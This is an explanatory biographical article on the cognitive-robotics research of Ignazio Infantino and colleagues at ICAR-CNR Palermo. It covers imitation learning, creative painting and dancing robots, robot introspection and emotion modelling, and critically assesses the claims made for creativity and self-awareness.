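# Ignazio Infantino: Career and Research in Cognitive Robotics at ICAR-CNR Palermo

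## Education, posts and research community

Ignazio Infantino is an Italian researcher in computer vision and cognitive robotics. He works in Palermo, Sicily, at the Institute for High Performance Computing and Networking (ICAR), part of the National Research Council (CNR), Italy's main public research body. Since the late 1990s he has published with colleagues at ICAR and the University of Palermo on artificial vision and on robots that learn by watching people, dance, report on their own hardware and adapt to the state of their own bodies. Some of these papers use the vocabulary of self-awareness and machine consciousness, and the most interesting question about them is how far the experiments justify it. He wrote nearly all of his papers with co-authors, who share responsibility for the claims.

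### Degrees and posts

Infantino took his master's degree and doctorate at the University of Palermo and has been a research scientist at CNR since 2001, according to the author notes in *Roboception and adaptation in a cognitive robot* (Augello, Gaglio and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote. ICAR-CNR gives him the title *ing.*, the Italian title for an engineer, and says he designs intelligent software, with themes that include artificial vision and the three-dimensional reconstruction of complex scenes. By November 2024 he was a *Primo Ricercatore* ("first researcher") in social and interactive robotics, according to *Progetto HISTRION* (Attinasi, Gaglio and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a robot actor to which he contributed.

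Infantino's earliest papers are about computer vision. The first one listed in dblp's *BibTeX records*, a computer science bibliography, dates from 1999 and concerns object recognition. Its abstract, given on FIT FORTHEM's *Ignazio Infantino*, an author page on a University of Palermo site, describes several vision modules that work on the same scene and adjust to each other's results, so that the system can detect when two of them disagree and re-examine the scene. In 2000 he presented a paper in Tokyo with Roberto Cipolla and Antonio Chella on building a three-dimensional model of a piece of architecture from ordinary photographs and a map. This is difficult because the settings and positions of the cameras are unknown. In the version that Infantino and Chella published a year later, the program starts from a flat façade and works out how that plane projects onto each photograph, which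 gives a first estimate of each camera's settings and position. It then corrects the estimate by matching points in the photographs to points on the map.

Another 2001 paper is closer to the later robotics work. It describes neural networks that turn video of moving objects into symbolic statements about them, with trial applications in monitoring a robotic arm suitable for work in space and in surveillance of a computer centre. Almost all of the Palermo researchers' later work also involves turning raw images into statements a machine can reason with.

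An online database of computer scientists lists at least 68 papers under Ignazio Infantino's name between 1999 and 2024. Cognitive robotics is the main subject of his career, but he has also published on sign language recognition, software for reading images from microarrays (a laboratory technique for measuring gene activity) and identifying people from their gaze movements. ICAR's profile also connects him with projects on freight logistics, document management and DNA sequencing for cancer diagnosis. Such a mixture is fairly normal at a public research institute that depends partly on project funding.

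### Antonio Chella and the Palermo circle

Antonio Chella, who heads the RoboticsLab at the University of Palermo, co-wrote most of Infantino's early papers. Chella was born in Florence in 1961. He took a degree in electronic engineering at Palermo in 1988 and a doctorate in 1993 with a thesis on neural networks for robot vision, and became professor of robotics there in 2001. The Conscious Robots biography *Antonio Chella* lists machine consciousness and cognitive architectures (overall designs for an artificial mind) among his main interests.

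Chella co-authored sixteen of the eighteen papers by Infantino that dblp lists from 1999 to 2007. The two published another joint article, on imitation, in *Interaction Studies* in 2008. Their next joint paper, an article on humanoid dancing, appeared in 2016.

During this gap, Infantino wrote with other colleagues. Filippo Vella, who joined ICAR in 2006 after working at the chip maker STMicroelectronics, appears as a co-author from 2008. Giovanni Pilato, whose fields include knowledge representation and natural language processing, appears from 2011, and Agnese Augello, who models virtual agents and social robots, from 2013. Salvatore Gaglio, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Palermo who is associated with ICAR, is a co-author on papers from 2007 to 2023. The papers on robot introspection and artificial pain sound closest to Chella's interest in machine consciousness,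 but they come mostly from this period and do not list him as an author. His influence on them is plausible, given the shared surroundings.

### ICAR and its robotics groups

ICAR has three sites, in Rende (near Cosenza), Naples and Palermo. Infantino belongs to its Cognitive Systems for Robotics group. ICAR-CNR names no head for the group and lists ten members: Angelo Cangelosi, Chella, Alessia Fantini, Giovanni Maria Farinella, Gaglio, Infantino, Antonio Lieto, Pilato, Vella and Gianpaolo Vitale. Several have their main post elsewhere. Lieto, for example, is an associate professor at the University of Salerno and a research associate at ICAR's Palermo site. Umberto Maniscalco, who worked with Infantino on artificial pain, heads a separate Human-Robot Interaction group, according to his ICAR-CNR profile.

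The Cognitive Systems group wants to study models from cognitive science and build them into working machines for health care, education and social support. Its statement of goals adds that the research "will include ethical and awareness aspects" for social robots and autonomous systems. The significance of this is unclear, because it refers to future work and the group defines neither word. "Awareness" might mean a robot's knowledge of its own condition, as Augello and colleagues use the word in the 2023 paper, or awareness of context, as in the title of AMICO, a medical assistance project that the group also lists. The group gives no plan for ethics as definite as its technical plans, which are to clean up sensor data, read verbal and non-verbal social signals, plan actions that suit a social situation, and recognise and express emotion.

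### The BICA meetings and the 2018 workshop

Much of the group's work went to the biologically inspired cognitive architectures (BICA) community, which has a society, a conference and a journal for researchers who model artificial minds on what is known of natural ones. Infantino co-wrote papers for its meetings in Arlington, Virginia (2011), Palermo (2012), Moscow (2017) and Guadalajara, Mexico (2022). The papers cover related subjects: vision and emotion in human-machine interaction, a colour representation that robots and people can share, the processing of social signals by a humanoid, and the recognition of a person's mood when a machine is providing assistance.

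The Palermo meeting was the BICA Society's first in Europe, and the society chose the city to acknowledge the RoboticsLab's support. Chella was one of the four editors of the proceedings. Infantino's documented role in BICA is as a regular author. He also co-wrote at least five articles for the community's journal, *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*: one in 2013 on adding a creative process to a cognitive architecture, one in 2015 on how to evaluate a machine's creativity, and three in 2016 on making artworks and dances.

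Infantino edited the proceedings of the Italian symposium on advanced database systems, held in June 2008 at Mondello, outside Palermo, with Gaglio and Domenico Saccà. He also edited the papers from the sixth International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Cognition, held in Palermo from 2 to 4 July 2018, with Chella and Lieto (*Artificial Intelligence and Cognition 2018*; Chella, Infantino and Lieto, 2019). All three editors gave ICAR as an affiliation. Infantino also contributed a paper, written with Patrizia Ribino and Carmelo Lodato, on using goals and norms to govern how a robot behaves around others.

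### Museums, factories and a robot actor

Since about 2019, applications have become more prominent in Infantino's research, including assistance for heart patients, technology for cultural sites and industrial robots. *Digital Twin Enabled Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), written with Carmelo Mineo, describes a framework for assembly work in which people and robots share a space without the usual fence. The framework relies on a digital twin, a running software copy of the physical system. A short 2024 paper, *Enhancing Interaction in Industrial Collaborative Robots with Advanced AI Solutions*, continues this line of work.

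The other 2024 paper, *VALUE*, has full experimental results. VALUE is a system of smart glasses and phones for museum visitors. According to its *VALUE* project page, ICAR aimed to determine in real time exactly where a visitor stands and which detail of an object they are looking at. Mazzamuto, Di Mauro and colleagues tested the system in a single room of the Palazzo Bellomo gallery in Syracuse. Infantino is one of the paper's eleven authors and the only one from ICAR; most of the others work at the University of Catania.

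The system locates a visitor by comparing the current camera frame with stored frames from the same room, whose positions are known, and using the position of the closest match. The median error was 37 centimetres in position and 4.45 degrees in direction, which is accurate enough to tell neighbouring exhibits apart in many rooms. But the average error in direction was almost 59 degrees. Since the median was so small, the worse half of the frames must have missed by more than 110 degrees on average. Mazzamuto and colleagues do not discuss this gap between the median and the average.

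The team had more success finding details inside a painting. The room contains an Annunciation, and they wanted the glasses to recognise eight parts of it, such as the Virgin or a window. A single object detector scored between 3 and 26 out of 100 on these parts (the score rewards correct detections and penalises false alarms). When the team added a second detector that searched only within the painting, the scores rose to between 70 and 95. With the HoloLens 2 glasses, eye tracking then identifies the part the visitor is looking at.

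HISTRION, the robot actor, is closer to the group's older interests. Attinasi and colleagues proposed a play, *Tutti uniti per Liolà*, for human actors and a Pepper robot (a wheeled humanoid, somewhat smaller than an adult) at the Teatro della Posta Vecchia in Agrigento. The robot would follow a script but also improvise. Infantino alone signed the chapter on the software, and under the proposal he would be scientifically and technically responsible for designing and building it. This is his clearest leading role in the documents, but it was still only planned, and the team had yet to find sponsors.

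His design combines a chatbot built on a large language model with a module for movement and gesture and a cognitive architecture that includes artificial emotions, a creativity module and a "theory of mind" (a model of what other people think and feel). He estimated that the detailed design would take about one person-month and the programming four, plus two weeks of final tuning. That seems short for so many abilities, even with open-source parts and the group's earlier software. He also lists ethics under social behaviour, alongside roles and norms, but does not explain what the ethics module would do.

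In 2026 Infantino served on two conference committees. SAI Conference's *Ignazio Infantino* page lists him on the programme committee of a meeting in Berlin on 15 and 16 October. In *The Mind Behind the Machine*, the organisers of EuAReman, a remanufacturing workshop in Palermo from 7 to 9 October, named him as a member of their organising committee.

### Ideas that the papers share

The broadest concept running through this body of work is the cognitive architecture, the design of an artificial mind's permanent parts and how information moves between them. In a robot, these parts include perception, memory, planning and the choice of action, and they stay in place when the task changes. The architecture that Augello and colleagues use has a short-term memory for the current task and the state of the robot's body, and a long-term memory for the movements the robot can make, with the cost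 and reward of each.

The Cognitive Systems group divides information processing into three areas, which it calls subconceptual, conceptual and symbolic. When a robot has a lemon in front of its camera, the subconceptual area contains only measurements, such as a yellow patch and a curved edge, with nothing yet to mark them as belonging to one object. The conceptual area groups these measurements by their similarity to other things of the same colour, size and shape. The symbolic area contains the word "lemon", which attaches to that grouping, along with whatever the robot can infer from the word, such as that lemons are sour. Without some such link between measurements and words, the robot could use the word but could not pick out a lemon.

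In the Palermo papers, the bridge is a conceptual space, a geometric representation in which each quality is a dimension, each thing is a point, and similar things lie close together. A paint shop's colour chart works this way. Its dimensions might be hue, lightness and strength of colour, with cream near ivory and far from navy. "Blue" is a region of the chart, and a shade that nobody has seen before gets its name from the region where it falls. In the abstracts on FIT FORTHEM, the same idea covers movements as well as objects. A robot can build up the representation from what it observes, in order to learn a sequence of actions, and can also use it to find what a symbol refers to in the scene. The choice of dimensions matters a good deal, since two things that are close together on one set may be far apart on another. The group hopes that programs can derive part of this geometry from data,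 including data from the web.

To give a robot a reason to act, the group turned to the Psi model of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, a theory of how cognition, emotion and motivation work together. In the model, an agent has needs, each with a target value. When the present level of a need is far from its target, an urge arises and influences what the agent does next. For example, someone who has drunk enough does not think about water, but after two hours in the sun that person is thirsty enough to look for a tap. Urges can also conflict with a task. A thirsty person in a job interview will probably stay in the chair, at least for a while.

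The Psi model allows for needs other than bodily ones. Maniscalco, Pilato, Infantino and colleagues gave a social robot demands for affiliation, competence and certainty as well as physiological ones. In a program, either kind of need is a number with a target, and an urge is the distance between them. The Psi model leaves open whether there is anything more to a need when the number concerns the robot's own body.

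## Learning by imitation and creating art

Between 2004 and 2008, Infantino, Chella and Haris Dindo, a robotics researcher at the University of Palermo, worked on robots that learn by watching people. A programmer who specifies every movement has to start again when the task changes, and a robot that learns by trial and error has too many possibilities to try. A demonstration reduces both kinds of work, but the robot still has to decide which part of it to copy. The group worked first on copying the posture of a hand and then on reproducing the effect of an action.

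### The robotic hand

*A Posture Sequence Learning System for an Anthropomorphic Robotic Hand* (Chella, Dindo and colleagues, 2004) describes a mechanical hand that imitates the gestures of a person in front of a camera. To do this, the system has to convert images into joint angles. The method in *A Cognitive Architecture* (Infantino, Chella and colleagues, 2005) finds the fingertips in the image and follows them as they move. It then uses a model of the hand's joints to calculate angles that would put the fingertips in those positions, which is known as inverse kinematics. The system builds up its knowledge of gestures in conceptual spaces, where similar gestures lie close together.

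The researchers later mounted a robotic hand on a PUMA 200, an industrial arm. *A Cognitive Framework for Imitation Learning* (Infantino, 2006) describes how this robot learns movement primitives, short basic movements that it can combine into longer actions. Chella, Dindo and Infantino report that the robot could classify and imitate "a rich set" of them.

### Con-SCIS and the effect of an action

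In *Learning High-Level Tasks through Imitation*, Chella, Dindo and Infantino (2006) presented Con-SCIS ("conceptual space based cognitive imitation system"), an architecture that stores a task as symbols for objects and their relations. It uses goal-level imitation, which means it tries to reproduce an action's effect on objects, whatever path the hand takes. A robot that only copies movements will fail to grasp a cup if someone has moved it. Chella, Dindo and Gaglio explain the steps in *Learning through Observation and Imitation*, an overview that draws on Infantino's joint papers.

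Vision software first separates the objects from the background and measures their shape, colour and position. Each object becomes a point in two conceptual spaces, a perceptual space for its shape and colour and a situation space for its position and its relation to the other objects. When the robot sees an unfamiliar object, it asks the person what it is and uses the answer to label a region of conceptual space, so "red" comes to cover a cluster of similar points. Meanwhile, the program tracks the person's hand and divides its motion into events such as grasping and releasing.

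Some of the objects on the table have nothing to do with the task. The program treats an object as relevant if the person moves it or places something in relation to it. It also records any object that starts close to a relevant one, and classes the rest as context. The designers chose the cutoff distance for "close" by experiment. Chella and colleagues concede that reliable sorting would require access to the demonstrator's hidden mental states, so they used this rule of thumb.

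*Learning high-level manipulative tasks through imitation* (Infantino, 2006) describes experiments in a simplified two-dimensional world. For example, this world might contain a red circle, a blue square, a yellow triangle close to the square and a green star in the far corner. If a person picks up the circle and puts it down just to the right of the square, the program records the circle and the square as relevant, the triangle as part of the situation and the star as context.

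Later, the robot sees the same circle and square, but the square has moved 20 centimetres and the star is gone. The robot compares the new scene with every scene it has watched, trying different pairings between the objects on the table and those in its memory. It scores each pairing on matching shapes, colours and starting arrangements, then chooses the highest score, or the most recent demonstration if there is a tie. Repeating the original movement would leave the circle in the wrong place, so the robot looks up the square's current position, works out the spot to its right and plans a new path and grip.

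The overview describes this process as inferring the user's intention, which seems too strong. The person in the example may have wanted the circle beside the square, or may only have wanted to clear the spot where the circle had been. Con-SCIS would recover the same final arrangement in both cases and treat it as the user's goal. That is often safe for assembling objects, and the group planned to add inference about mental states later.

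The researchers tested Con-SCIS on object assembly tasks, both in simulation and with a robotic arm and hand. The overview illustrates one successful run, in which the robot reaches for an object, grasps it and carries it to the right place. The demonstration is still useful because it shows the whole system working, from camera to fingers, but the overview doesn't include a success rate or the number of trials, so it is unclear how often the matching went wrong.

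### The painting architecture

Infantino's work on creativity, mostly with Augello, Pilato and Vella, also combines perception with stored knowledge, but here the program's output is meant to depart from its visual input. *Artwork creation by a cognitive architecture integrating computational creativity* (Augello, Infantino, Lieto and colleagues, 2016) describes a digital painter based on MicroPsi, a software architecture that implements the Psi model of motivation. Its main example is a portrait in the style of Giuseppe Arcimboldo, the sixteenth-century painter who composed faces out of fruit and flowers.

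The painting program's two main urges are competence and certainty. Competence rises when a finished work matches the program's plan for it, and certainty rises when viewers like the result. Viewers can give comments as well as scores, and Augello, Infantino and colleagues (2015), in *Creativity evaluation in a cognitive architecture*, use language-processing software to estimate viewers' satisfaction from their comments. Both values contribute to the program's motivation, and the program starts a picture when its motivation is high enough. Unlike thirst, which fades once a person drinks, the program's inclination to paint increases with success.

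Strong motivation also raises the program's activation, which lowers its "resolution level", so that it processes less detail and works faster. Weak motivation has the opposite effect. The resolution level also controls how far a memory search can depart from the most typical match, and how closely the program checks what it finds. The paper gives no formula for these links.

The architecture also draws on dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, automatic, associative thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning. Augello and colleagues have both kinds of process produce and criticise ideas, because they consider it too crude to leave production to the fast processes and criticism to the slow ones. Fast thinking can explore new associations or reuse one that worked before, while slow thinking can check a result or deliberately try a new direction.

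The program's long-term memory has a separate domain for each kind of thing, such as faces or flowers. Each domain consists of self-organising maps, which are neural networks laid out as grids. Each unit in a grid represents the average of a group of similar images, and neighbouring units represent similar groups. Another map, in working memory, groups image details by rough features regardless of domain. For example, it might group an eye with a small daisy because the rectangles enclosing them are similar in size.

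To replace an eye, the program retrieves what normally belongs in that part of the face and looks it up in the cross-domain map. This lookup returns a list of candidates from the flower domain. The program compares them with the original eye using colour counts in three colour systems and two sets of twelve texture measurements. It normally picks the most similar flower, but a wider search includes candidates farther from the centre of the group.

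Slow thinking then takes over, and a face-detection program examines the imagined picture. If it finds a face, the painting can go ahead. If it does not, a set of rules determines whether to search again, replace the flower domain with another or relax the check. During the painting, the program compares the work with its plan and may accept some differences, such as a smaller range of colours, while rejecting others.

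The paper shows several finished portraits but reports no human ratings. Augello and colleagues planned to compare their system with programs that choose replacements at random or by fixed rules, and expected human judges to rate theirs higher because of its cognitive basis. Without such a comparison, readers cannot tell whether the urges and the two kinds of thinking improve the pictures. A much simpler program that swapped in the best-matching flower and ran a face detector might do about as well.

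### The dancing robot

The dance work, which used a small humanoid robot called NAO, offers more evidence from human viewers. In *Exploiting Interactive Genetic Algorithms for Creative Humanoid Dancing*, Manfré, Augello and colleagues (2016) treat a dance as a string of short movements, one for each interval between beats. They created twenty basic movements with professional dancers, and a choreographer set the probability that any movement would follow any other. If the robot falls over during a combination, the program makes that combination less likely or rules it out.

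A further table of probabilities links the movements to the loudness of the music, on a scale of nine levels. The program turns a piece of music into a sequence of loudness levels, then uses a hidden Markov model to find the most probable sequence of movements to go with it. This standard method infers a hidden sequence from a visible one, such as words from sound in speech recognition. Here it infers the dance from the loudness levels, as if the movements had caused the music.

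A genetic algorithm produces the loudness table, which determines the robot's style. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random tables. In each round, it takes 100 tables as parents and cuts and recombines their rows to make the next generation. A formula scores every table, in most versions by comparing its dance with a sequence of 73 movements that a choreographer supplied. A human teacher also watches simulations of five randomly chosen dances. The algorithm keeps the tables for the dances the teacher likes, whatever their score, and the robot's repertoire is complete when there are 100 such tables.

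Manfré and colleagues tried four scoring formulas and suggested that one might be the most creative because it needs no example to imitate. They compare it to a self-taught dancer. It is based on the correlation between the loudness of the music and the numbers that identify the movements. But the choreographer numbered the movements so that similar ones were next to each other. The formula therefore rewards higher-numbered movements in louder passages, whether or not those movements suit loud music.

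Manfrè, Infantino and colleagues (2016), in *An automatic system for humanoid dance creation*, asked three professional judges to assess an earlier version for the robot's rhythm, the aesthetic effect of its dance, how well the movements suited the musical genre and the overall performance, and describe all the evaluations as "very satisfying". Infantino, Augello and colleagues (2016), in *ROBODANZA*, then put the robot on stage for three live performances, using a basic choreography they had sketched with professional dancers. The robot danced alongside human performers and followed the rhythm as they clapped and tapped on a table. Augello, Infantino and colleagues (2016), in *Creation and cognition for humanoid live dancing*, report positive feedback from audiences at live shows, though some of it was presumably for the human performers.

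The next step was to take movements directly from people. In Infantino, Augello and colleagues (2017), *Learning by demonstration for a dancing robot within a computational creativity framework*, a person dances in front of a 3D camera and the system converts the postures into positions of the robot's joints. Audiences rated dances built from the movements of people with different levels of skill, and the ratings matched the quality and richness of the original movements.

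In *Creative Robot Dance with Variational Encoder*, Augello, Cipolla and colleagues (2017) replaced the fixed set of movements with a neural network that generates new ones. They recorded four people improvising to music: two with little dance experience, a keen amateur and a professional couple dancer. They concentrated on the upper body so the robot would stay upright.

Their network is an adapted variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder compresses data into a few numbers and rebuilds the data from them. The variational kind represents each input as a bell curve over those numbers and rebuilds it from a random point on the curve, so that different points give variations on what it has learned. Standard training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

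E[log p(x|z)] − D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is a movement and z is its compressed form. The expression before the minus sign rewards accurate rebuilding. D measures how much the network's curves, q, differ from a standard bell curve, p. Subtracting it keeps the compressed space orderly enough to draw new movements from. The researchers changed the source of the random point, so that the loudness of the music sets the centre of the curve and the variation in the music sets its width. They also trained the network to produce the next movement instead of repeating the current one. During a performance, the network turns the musical values for each beat interval into one movement.

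Augello and colleagues measured the variance in the robot's joint movements and took higher variance as a sign of greater creativity. Averaged over ten joint movements, the variance rose from 0.13 after one pass through the training data to 0.41 after 25. Much of the increase comes from a single movement, the right shoulder swinging up and down. Without it, the average fell slightly, from about 0.33 after five passes to 0.30 after 25. Variance is a doubtful measure of creativity, since a robot that moved at random would also score well. Augello and colleagues suggest that audiences prefer varied movement, but admit to having "no rigorous experimental evidence" for this.

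### Novelty and human approval

The group presented ROBODANZA at a conference on computational creativity, a field that ICCC's *The Seventh International Conference on Computational Creativity* (2016) defines by behaviour that "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". Manfré and colleagues apply a similar test to their robot. When the teacher likes a dance that does not do well under the scoring formula, they count it as a genuine creation because its style is new and "pleasant to the evaluator". They also call creativity "completely subjective".

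Their own procedure shows that this criterion is easy to meet. The first generation of tables is random, and the teacher chooses from it before the program has learned anything. If the teacher likes one of those dances, it meets the criterion because it is new and pleases the evaluator, even though the program has only combined a choreographer's movements at random.

The unbiased observers in the conference's definition may be hard to find, because approval also depends on things other than the work. *Seeing Is Believing*, from Neuroscience News, reports experiments in which people rated an AI system as more creative when they saw more of the drawing process and of the robot at work, even though the drawings were identical. A live audience watching a small humanoid dance sees both. Bruen and Jeon (2025), in *AI-Supported Dance Performances Provoke Audiences to Seek Creative Merit and Meaning*,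 found that people were more willing to see artistic merit in work by generative AI when they did not know that AI had made it.

Human guidance affects the result too. In a study reported by Nautilus, judges rated drawings by visual artists the most creative, followed by those by the general population, AI with human guidance and, far behind, AI without it. The Palermo robot had a lot of guidance, including from the choreographer who set its transitions and the teacher who chose its style.

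One could reply that people also judge human artists by their work, and that luck plays a part in human art. A painter who keeps an accidental ink spill still gets the credit, but the painter saw that it was worth keeping. In the dance system, the robot produces the accidents and the teacher judges which are worth keeping. The painting program has a better claim to credit because it chooses among its own results, although its main standard is a face detector, and a picture can contain a face without being good.

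A fairer test of the dancing robot would have one NAO perform its own dances, a choreographer's dances and random sequences of the same twenty movements for viewers who were not told which was which. If viewers could not tell the robot's dances from the random ones, or did not like them more, the learning would have added little that an audience could see.

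## A robot that reports its own state and reads human emotion

After the imitation projects, Infantino worked with Pilato, Vella and Riccardo Rizzo, another CNR researcher in Palermo, on a robot that observes itself and tells people what it finds. They called this ability introspection. *Human-robot interaction based on introspective capability* (Pilato, Rizzo and colleagues, 2012) presented the idea and experiments on a humanoid. *Humanoid Introspection* (Infantino, Pilato and colleagues, 2013) divided the task into self-observation, in which the robot builds a representation of its internal state and understands it, and communication, in which it then puts that state into words.

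### From a sensor reading to a sentence

*A practical approach to Humanoid Introspection* (Infantino, Pilato and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest outline of the system. The system passes data about the robot's physical components and software modules through a self-organising map, an ontology and a conversational program. In an invented example, the motor in the robot's left knee begins to overheat while the robot is walking.

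The robot's sensors might measure the motor's temperature, the current it draws and the battery's remaining charge, while its computer measures how much processor time the walking program uses. These readings form a list of numbers, x. A designer would normally rescale them first, because otherwise a temperature of 70 degrees would count for far more than a current of two amperes.

The self-organising map is the same kind of network that the painting program uses to group images, but here it arranges information about the robot. Each unit i on the grid holds a list of numbers, w_i, as long as x. In the standard training method, the program finds the unit c whose list is closest to x, then moves that unit and its neighbours a little way towards x:

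w_i ← w_i + α h(c, i) (x − w_i)

Here α sets the size of the step, and h is largest at the winning unit and shrinks with distance across the grid. After many readings, similar states lie near each other on the map. Standing still might occupy one corner, normal walking another, and walking with a hot, strained knee a third. As the knee heats up, the winning unit shifts towards the third corner, perhaps before any single reading passes an alarm limit.

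Such a map always has a winning unit, even when the robot is in a state unlike anything in the training data. Unless the program checks how far x is from the winner, it will classify a new fault as the most similar old one. The map also groups states only by their numerical values, so nothing in it means "knee" or "too hot".

The ontology supplies that meaning. An ontology is a structured vocabulary that lists kinds of things and the relations between them in a form a program can reason with. This one might state that the knee motor is part of the left leg, that walking requires both legs and that overheating is a fault. Once the program has linked the third corner of the map to "overheated knee motor", it can infer that walking is at risk, although no sensor measures that. Pilato and colleagues describe the ontology as the robot's "working knowledge of its physical structure and functionalities".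 People still have to choose the terms. If the ontology had no term for a loose cable, the robot might register the change but could not name it.

Finally, a conversational agent, a program that converses with people in ordinary language, turns the entry into a sentence. When someone asks the robot how it is, it can answer that its left knee is too hot for walking. In the 2012 version, it can also describe how it perceives. These answers help people who could not interpret a table of motor currents, but an error at any earlier step will carry through to the answer. With a faulty thermometer, the robot would report just as fluently that a healthy knee was too hot.

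### Introspection, self-awareness and experience

The group takes its idea of introspection from the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, and uses the word to mean self-observation combined with communication with the outside world. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of examining one's thoughts and feelings. *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone, Morin and Racy, 2020) also uses the word more broadly, giving it as a synonym of self-awareness.

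Chella and colleagues define self-awareness as the ability to become the object of one's own attention. They separate it from awareness as experience, in which an agent perceives its surroundings "from within", as sensations, images and thoughts. A person can know facts about their body without feeling them. For example, a patient under local anaesthetic can watch the monitor and correctly report a pulse of 90 without feeling the surgeon's knife. The introspection system gives a robot this kind of knowledge about itself, and its success would not be evidence that the robot feels anything.

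It is less clear whether the system has self-awareness, because Chella and colleagues divide that ability into many parts. They do not discuss the earlier system, but their list can be used to test it. The table compares each part with the steps from sensor to sentence, and "no" means that none of those steps performs that part.

| Component | What it involves | Introspection system |
|---|---|---|
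| Self-description | Giving an account of oneself | Yes, for hardware and software |
| Metacognition | Awareness of one's own thoughts | In part |
| Insight | Identifying and expressing one's emotions | No |
| Agency | A feeling of causing one's own actions | No |
| Inner speech | Talking to oneself | No |
| Social comparison | Learning about oneself by comparison with others | No |
| Mental imagery | Picturing things, including oneself, that are not in view | No |
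| Future-oriented thinking | Imagining and planning one's own future | No |
| Theory of mind | Attributing beliefs, goals and feelings to others | No |

Metacognition is the hardest entry to judge. The robot observes its running processes, which are the closest thing a robot has to thoughts. But a robot may track the condition of a process without tracking its content. For example, it may detect that its face-recognition program is using 80 per cent of the processor without representing that it has just mistaken a coat stand for a person. People who think about their own thinking are usually concerned with mistakes of this kind.

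Chella and colleagues focus mainly on inner speech, which they built into a Pepper robot. When Pepper sees an apple on a table, its program produces the phrase "apple is a fruit" and feeds it back in as if someone had spoken it. The program then expects other fruit, so the robot looks for an orange. The robot can also use its camera and motor sensors to recognise a moving arm as its own, and it then produces the phrase "I grasp apple". Chella and colleagues call this "a simple form of self-awareness", though they tested it in a simplified setting and wrote some of the rules for expectations by hand.

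By that fairly low standard, the introspection system might qualify too, since it also represents the robot's own condition in words. The main difference is that Pepper's phrases return to the program and can change what the robot does next, while the introspection system addresses its phrases to a person. Chella and colleagues say their design needs further work on social comparison, mental imagery, future-oriented thinking and theory of mind before it could approach human self-awareness, so it is not surprising that the older system lacks them.

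### Is it only diagnostics?

A sceptic could say that this is diagnostics with a language interface. Cars have stored fault codes about their own engines for decades, and nobody calls them introspective. A program that read the codes aloud would make a car easier to repair but would not give it a new kind of self-knowledge.

One reply is that the robot's self-description is richer than a fault code. A code usually stands for one fault that an engineer foresaw, whereas the map reflects the pattern across many readings and the ontology connects that pattern to what the robot can do. If the ontology covers stairs, the robot could work out that it should not carry a tray upstairs, even if nobody had written that answer in advance. This is an advantage, but a good maintenance system could have it too.

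A better reply is that the sceptic has made the wrong distinction. A hiker who notices an aching knee and sits down has also made a kind of diagnosis, but it seems to be more than a readout because it changes what the hiker does. Some robots of the same period could pass this test. Krause, Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2012), in *Crossing Boundaries*, used the results of introspection to adjust a robot's configuration automatically, from single components up to the whole agent. Pilato and colleagues say their robot uses its self-knowledge to talk to people, so the sceptic is mostly right about the Palermo system, although its designers could answer the objection by connecting the ontology to the programs that choose the robot's actions.

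An ontology from the University of Bremen defines this requirement precisely. Maimon, Wald and colleagues presented the work, *INTERO*, at a robotics workshop on 10 December 2025 and published it on 15 February 2026. They cite none of the Palermo papers, so they seem to have developed similar ideas independently. *INTERO* deals with interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat or hunger. The robotic equivalents include physical signals, such as temperature and motor strain, and computational ones, such as the time the robot takes to reach a decision.

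Maimon and colleagues first need a way to tell inside from outside. They use a Markov blanket, a set of boundary variables that screens off one group of variables from the rest:

P(S | U − S) = P(S | B)

U is the set of all variables, S is the set of those inside the robot, and B is the set of those at its boundary. The equation means that, given the boundary values, the outside world provides no further information about the inside. In their example, the room's temperature and the processor's temperature affect each other only through the temperature of the robot's outer shell.

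An interoceptive signal must be internal to the robot, some part of the robot must monitor it, and some part must have the function of regulating it. Battery charge qualifies if the robot can notice that it is low and go to recharge, even if the battery sometimes runs out on the way. The ontology's logical rules express these only as necessary conditions, so a program can use them to rule a signal out but cannot conclude from them alone that a signal is interoceptive.

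Under this definition, the hot knee would count only if the robot could cool or rest it. The Palermo robot is a difficult case because a person who hears its complaint may switch the motor off, much as a parent feeds a crying baby. But the baby's cry functions to regulate its hunger, whereas the robot's sentence functions to inform someone, so the knee would probably fail the test. Maimon and colleagues make no claim about consciousness, even for signals that meet the definition. They state that robots "lack mental states" and cannot be aware of their bodies as people are. INTERO is also at an early stage, with definitions and worked examples but no robot experiment so far.

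### Emotional contagion and colour

A robot can measure its own motor temperatures, but it has to infer a person's emotions from outward signs. The group had started on this problem in *Vision and emotional flow in a cognitive architecture for human-machine interaction* (Pilato, Vella and colleagues, 2011), a paper for the 2011 BICA meeting. They gave their humanoid a need for social interaction, which finding and recognising a human face should help to meet. They also proposed a simple form of emotional contagion, in which people catch each other's moods. When the robot detects a specific object in the scene, an "emotional index" tends to bring its emotional state into line with the person's. If a child holding a toy looked pleased, for instance, and the toy were the specified object, the robot's state would move towards pleasure.

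This kind of alignment could make a robot better company, but people do not always need it. A frightened patient is better off with a calm nurse than with a frightened one. A care robot would need a way to recognise a mood without adopting it, or to adopt it only in part.

The group added colour at the next year's meeting, in *I Feel Blue* (Infantino, Pilato and colleagues, 2013). The people and objects that the robot recognises affect its emotional state, within an architecture inspired by the Psi model. The robot also associates colours with emotions, which is meant to put it "in tune" with the people around it. To represent colour, the paper draws on two accounts of how people divide up the spectrum, one emphasising universals and the other the influence of language.

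The choice between them affects whether one robot could suit everybody. Italian speakers commonly use separate words for light blue (*azzurro*) and dark blue (*blu*), where English speakers use "blue" for both. Emotional associations also vary. The paper's title works in English because feeling blue means feeling sad, but in Italian a *fifa blu*, a "blue fright", is a bad scare. A robot that learned its associations from English speakers could misjudge the mood of a blue room in Palermo.

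### Does a robot partner need emotions?

Infantino (2012) was the sole author of the chapter *Affective human-humanoid interaction through cognitive architecture* in Zaier's (2012) collection *The Future of Humanoid Robots*. It distinguishes a robot that helps with an activity from one that acts as a partner. The helper benefits from recognising what a person is doing and intends to do. The partner has to share in the emotional side of the relationship, but Infantino, citing work by Lori Malatesta and colleagues, writes that it is "not essential to equip the robot with emotions". The robot does need to be able to detect people's emotions.

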